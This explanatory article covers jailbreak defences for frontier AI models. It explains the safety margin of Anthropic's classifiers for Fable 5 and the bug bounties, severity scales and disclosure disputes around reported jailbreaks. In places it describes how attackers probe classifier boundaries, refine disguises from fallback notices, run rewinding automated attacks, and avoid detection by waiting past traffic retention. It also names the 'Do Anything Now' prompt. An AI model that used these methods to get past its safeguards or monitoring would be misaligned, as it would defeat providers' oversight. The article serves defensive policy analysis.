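Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it. Someone who repeated Amazon's requests might therefore get similar answers from the fallback model, unless its own safeguards intervened. The new classifier is more useful for harder problems, where it stops people from using the technique to access abilities only Fable 5 has.

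Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the model, also called its safeguards a little too trigger-happy.

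### The safety margin

Many of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very safe to get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and says Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score with a random error of about one unit, and that harmful requests have an average score of h. The provider blocks everything above h − m, where m is the safety margin. Suppose also that harmless requests about security have an average score four units below h, with the same spread. Then

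P(harmful request passes) = Φ(−m)

P(harmless request blocked) = Φ(m − 4)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe Anthropic's classifiers.

| Safety margin m | Harmful requests that pass | Average attempts needed | Harmless security requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 740 | 16% |

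Raising the margin from 2 to 3 makes a blind search about 17 times as long, but blocks seven times as many harmless requests. The table assumes that each attempt gets a fresh random error. In practice, a classifier may make the same error on a given disguise every time, in which case resending the request would not help the attacker.

If such a disguise lowers the score by d units, requests up to h − m + d can pass. When d is smaller than m, every request that passes is still less dangerous than those the provider most wants to stop. A disguise that lowers the score by 1.5 units would let some harmful requests through with a margin of 1, but not with a margin of 2.

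Anthropic uses the same idea to classify jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier, but only for requests inside the margin or sometimes for ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious kind. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor.

An attacker who sees a fallback notice after every flagged request can locate the boundary just as easily when the provider widens the margin. But finding it is less useful, because the requests that just get through are mostly harmless or get answers that other models would also give. To obtain anything dangerous, the attacker has to disguise the request much better.

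Probing can still help attackers find a working jailbreak. A change in wording that gets a mild request through may also make a more harmful one look safer, so an attacker could improve a disguise gradually. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about five days trying to apply an automated attack to these safeguards that UK AISI had taken months to develop. In that short time, it found no universal jailbreak, but had some success with single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks.

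Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind a conversation after a block and try again, for up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that the newer safeguards resist feedback-driven attacks better, at least in Anthropic's own testing. The test does not isolate the effect of the margin, because Anthropic had also improved the classifiers in other ways.

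A wide margin also creates more opportunities for minor bypasses, because the classifier blocks more requests that are not really dangerous. Each bypass looks like a failed safeguard to an outsider. Anthropic says the government withdrew a model over one such bypass, and the company has since proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

The extra false positives can also make attackers harder to spot. In the earlier example, 5% of a specialist's queries were flagged, compared with 11% of a careful attacker's. If a wider margin raised the specialist's rate to 10% and the attacker's stayed at 11%, they would average 20 and 22 flags in 200 queries. The provider could no longer tell them apart by counting flags and would have to look at what each was asking.

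Anthropic can do that because it requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including from business customers. It says the data will help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives, but admits that the policy does real harm to its relations with customers. Anthropic could use those records to tell whether an account is refining one disguise or doing varied security work.

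Anthropic has said that it intends to narrow its safeguards as they improve. The model has also changed since July. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a version that followed Fable 5.1, so the boundary that Amazon's researchers crossed in June may have moved.

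## Records of reported jailbreaks: bounties, disclosure and severity scores

Anthropic had a new classifier running within three weeks of Amazon's report on Fable 5. Providers try to get such reports routinely through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for what they find when they attack a system under agreed terms. Bounties help providers fix jailbreaks, but they are a poor measure of how many exist, because providers control most of what becomes public and anyone who finds a method can keep it secret.

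### What a report gives the defender

The terms of a bounty usually state which model people may attack, what they have to get it to do, and what counts as success. A researcher who succeeds reports the method to the provider in a single report, though finding it may have taken thousands of attempts. The provider reproduces the method, writes variations, and trains its classifiers on them or adjusts the model.

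UK AISI does similar work by arrangement. By the time the head of its red team gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the team had spent two years testing safeguards with most of the leading developers. Testers can also reuse reported attacks. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions and tests new models with attacks from them. In the November 2026 results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 for an even chance of success against Google's model and about 50 against OpenAI's.

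Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers with two such programmes. In the earlier one, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one method that worked on all ten, but that prototype refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more permissive version. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, as Kumari notes in *Explained*.

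In February 2025, Anthropic opened the newer version to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. This test accounts for the 3,700 hours mentioned earlier. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats. Four got through all eight, but only one did it with a universal jailbreak.

One success is too few to estimate how long such a search takes. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from one universal jailbreak in 660 hours to one in 146,000. The participants averaged only about 11 hours and 900 chats each. Together they sent almost half as many inputs as UK AISI's later automated attack, but that attack was one continuous search that built on its earlier failures, whereas most participants presumably started from scratch.

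### The current programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes very different terms.

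| | Weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | None |
| Publishing a finding | Only with the company's consent | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected providers | Legally unclear | Allowed |

The lack of payment is odd because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. The open terms may still attract people who care more about publishing their work than about money.

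### Anthropic's severity scale

Whoever receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgent it is. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter *Resilient Cyber*, argues that because nobody can fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, organisations need a standard measure of severity to know which to deal with first. Software security has had such a measure for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

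In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain (G) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that an expert has to sort through to find the parts that work scores lower.
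- Breadth (B) is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation (W) is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability (D) is how easily a threat actor could obtain the technique in the first place.

The initial level depends on the sum

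G + B + W + D

unless G is zero, in which case scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly the logarithm of something such as expected damage or the number of people who could use the method, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. Reviewers can raise the result but never lower it. They might do so if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if it produced a serious new vulnerability in widely used software.

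Discoverability is the score most closely related to how long a search takes. A technique gets the highest score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. "Do Anything Now", a prompt that users shared soon after ChatGPT's launch, would qualify. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that people could add it to almost any request. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work and/or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

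The "and/or" makes the score ambiguous when a tester finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and reports it privately. The jailbreak is easy to find, which suggests a high score, but a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, which suggests 0. Because the tester's silence doesn't stop someone else from finding it, a provider should score how hard the technique would be to find again, and treat confidentiality as a reason to fix it before it spreads.

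Discoverability can also change suddenly. UK AISI's automated attack took months of specialist work, so it would have scored 0 at first. If someone published working code, the attack would get the maximum score, although neither it nor the model had changed. A score is only useful with a date, and the provider needs to revise it when a method leaks.

### The Log4Shell example

Capability gain can move in the opposite direction. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool built into much software, which let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021.

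Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could. An attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems, so the jailbreak rates as serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the attacker gains nothing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. G is therefore zero, and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 even though the model did the same thing.

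A jailbreak becomes more serious if people learn about it, but less serious if they learn about the flaw.

Ending the scoring when capability gain (G) is zero keeps providers from treating every embarrassing answer as an emergency, but it can also make them miss a dangerous technique. A researcher who wants to demonstrate a jailbreak safely may well choose a flaw that everyone already knows. If the reviewer scores only that demonstration, G is zero and nobody considers whether the technique would work on unknown flaws. Under the draft, reviewers can avoid this only by testing the technique on harder problems before they score it.

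### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Kumari reported on 9 November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had released version 1.0 of its own framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. *The AI Security Landscape*, the June congressional testimony of the Forum's executive director, lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

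The framework scores each of four factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
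| Ease of deployment | Needs a knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware calls the two schemes strikingly similar and says Anthropic may have helped write the Forum's version, though it could not confirm this. Both measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the Forum's framework should treat Log4Shell much as Anthropic's does. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary usage policies and security ratings are enough to deal with it.

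The two schemes differ more on discovery. Anthropic's draft considers specialist labour and secrecy, while the Forum's criteria, as Tom's Hardware describes them, concern money, access and equipment. The queries in UK AISI's attack were cheap, which suggests an easy discovery, but the testers had privileged access because their accounts were exempt from banning. The attack would probably score 0 under either scheme, for different reasons.

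A framework could make the score less subjective by tying each level to the cost of a standard search, such as the random search whose cost FAR.AI estimated for each model. This would work poorly for jailbreaks that depend on a clever idea rather than persistence, so a reviewer would still have to judge those.

Some bounty programmes leave discovery out of their severity scores. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead scores how many models and vendors a technique affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it to a new topic. A count of affected vendors would be useful in an industry-wide framework, because each vendor has to fix the jailbreak separately.

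Who should write the standard is also disputed. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic's proposals as an attempt to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow, though, like the company, it describes the Amazon bypass as minor at most. Companies that rate their own failures have a reason to prefer a lenient scale. Outsiders can object during the Forum's public consultation, but the Forum's members will presumably make the final decision. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's test, is not a member of the Forum.

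### The dispute over disclosure

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that researchers who find a jailbreak usually have nowhere to report it. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme.

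In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He used the address the company's bounty programme gives for model problems and received only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at several developers but still reports mixed results. He says companies listen, but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act.

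Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered, since a record of a reported danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they give no direct evidence that it explains any particular case. Both also work in the field that would benefit from better terms for outside researchers.

Their criticism of non-disclosure agreements is easier to check. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. A temporary ban would be enough to stop attackers from using a method before the fix, so a permanent one mainly protects the company's reputation. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

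Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also received no acknowledgement that anyone had read their report. They dispute that fixes are necessarily slow, since some techniques let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's response to Amazon's report supports their claim about speed, at least for one narrow technique.

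Slow fixes don't justify refusing private reports of jailbreaks, but Google's argument is a stronger case for caution about publishing the details. A software patch usually removes the flaw, whereas a retrained classifier may block the reported wording and miss a close variant, so the details can remain dangerous after the fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* gives a similar reason for having experts review all the Forum's cyber material before publication.

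Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the provider has fixed the problem or a set waiting period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected providers sooner. Providers would publish their grading criteria, and an independent expert would ideally hear appeals.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside organisation to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once, and publish statistics on severity and time to fix. They base this proposal on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on companies choosing to respond.

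Providers already share and publish some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and an update to it from February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed in system cards that UK AISI's testers got past their safeguards. The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but each company chose what to include. Outsiders cannot use them to calculate how many serious reports a company received or how long it took to fix the problems reported.

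### Methods that nobody reports

Publishing every report would still leave out the jailbreaks that nobody reports. Criminals have no reason to report theirs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. Some honest researchers also stay out of reporting programs. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one Hacker News commenter wrote that the subject was well within their interests but that the non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. Others may stay quiet because probing for harmful output breaks the usage policy, and they aren't sure whether a company's promise not to take legal action covers jailbreaks.

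A fall in the number of reports could therefore mean that the safeguards have improved or that the people who can beat them have stopped reporting. Unreported methods are also likely to differ from reported ones, because a method that few others would find is worth more to someone who keeps it secret.

Providers could get a rough idea of the number missing from duplicate reports, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one group of testers finds n₁ jailbreaks, a second group working independently finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

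N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the groups find 20 and 15, with three in common. The estimated total is 100, of which they have found 32. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap.

Stored traffic can reveal some successful jailbreaks that nobody reported, because every use of a private method passes through the provider's system and a later classifier may recognise what an earlier one missed. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it could run each new classifier over the past month's traffic. Someone who used a method once and then waited more than 30 days could still escape notice.
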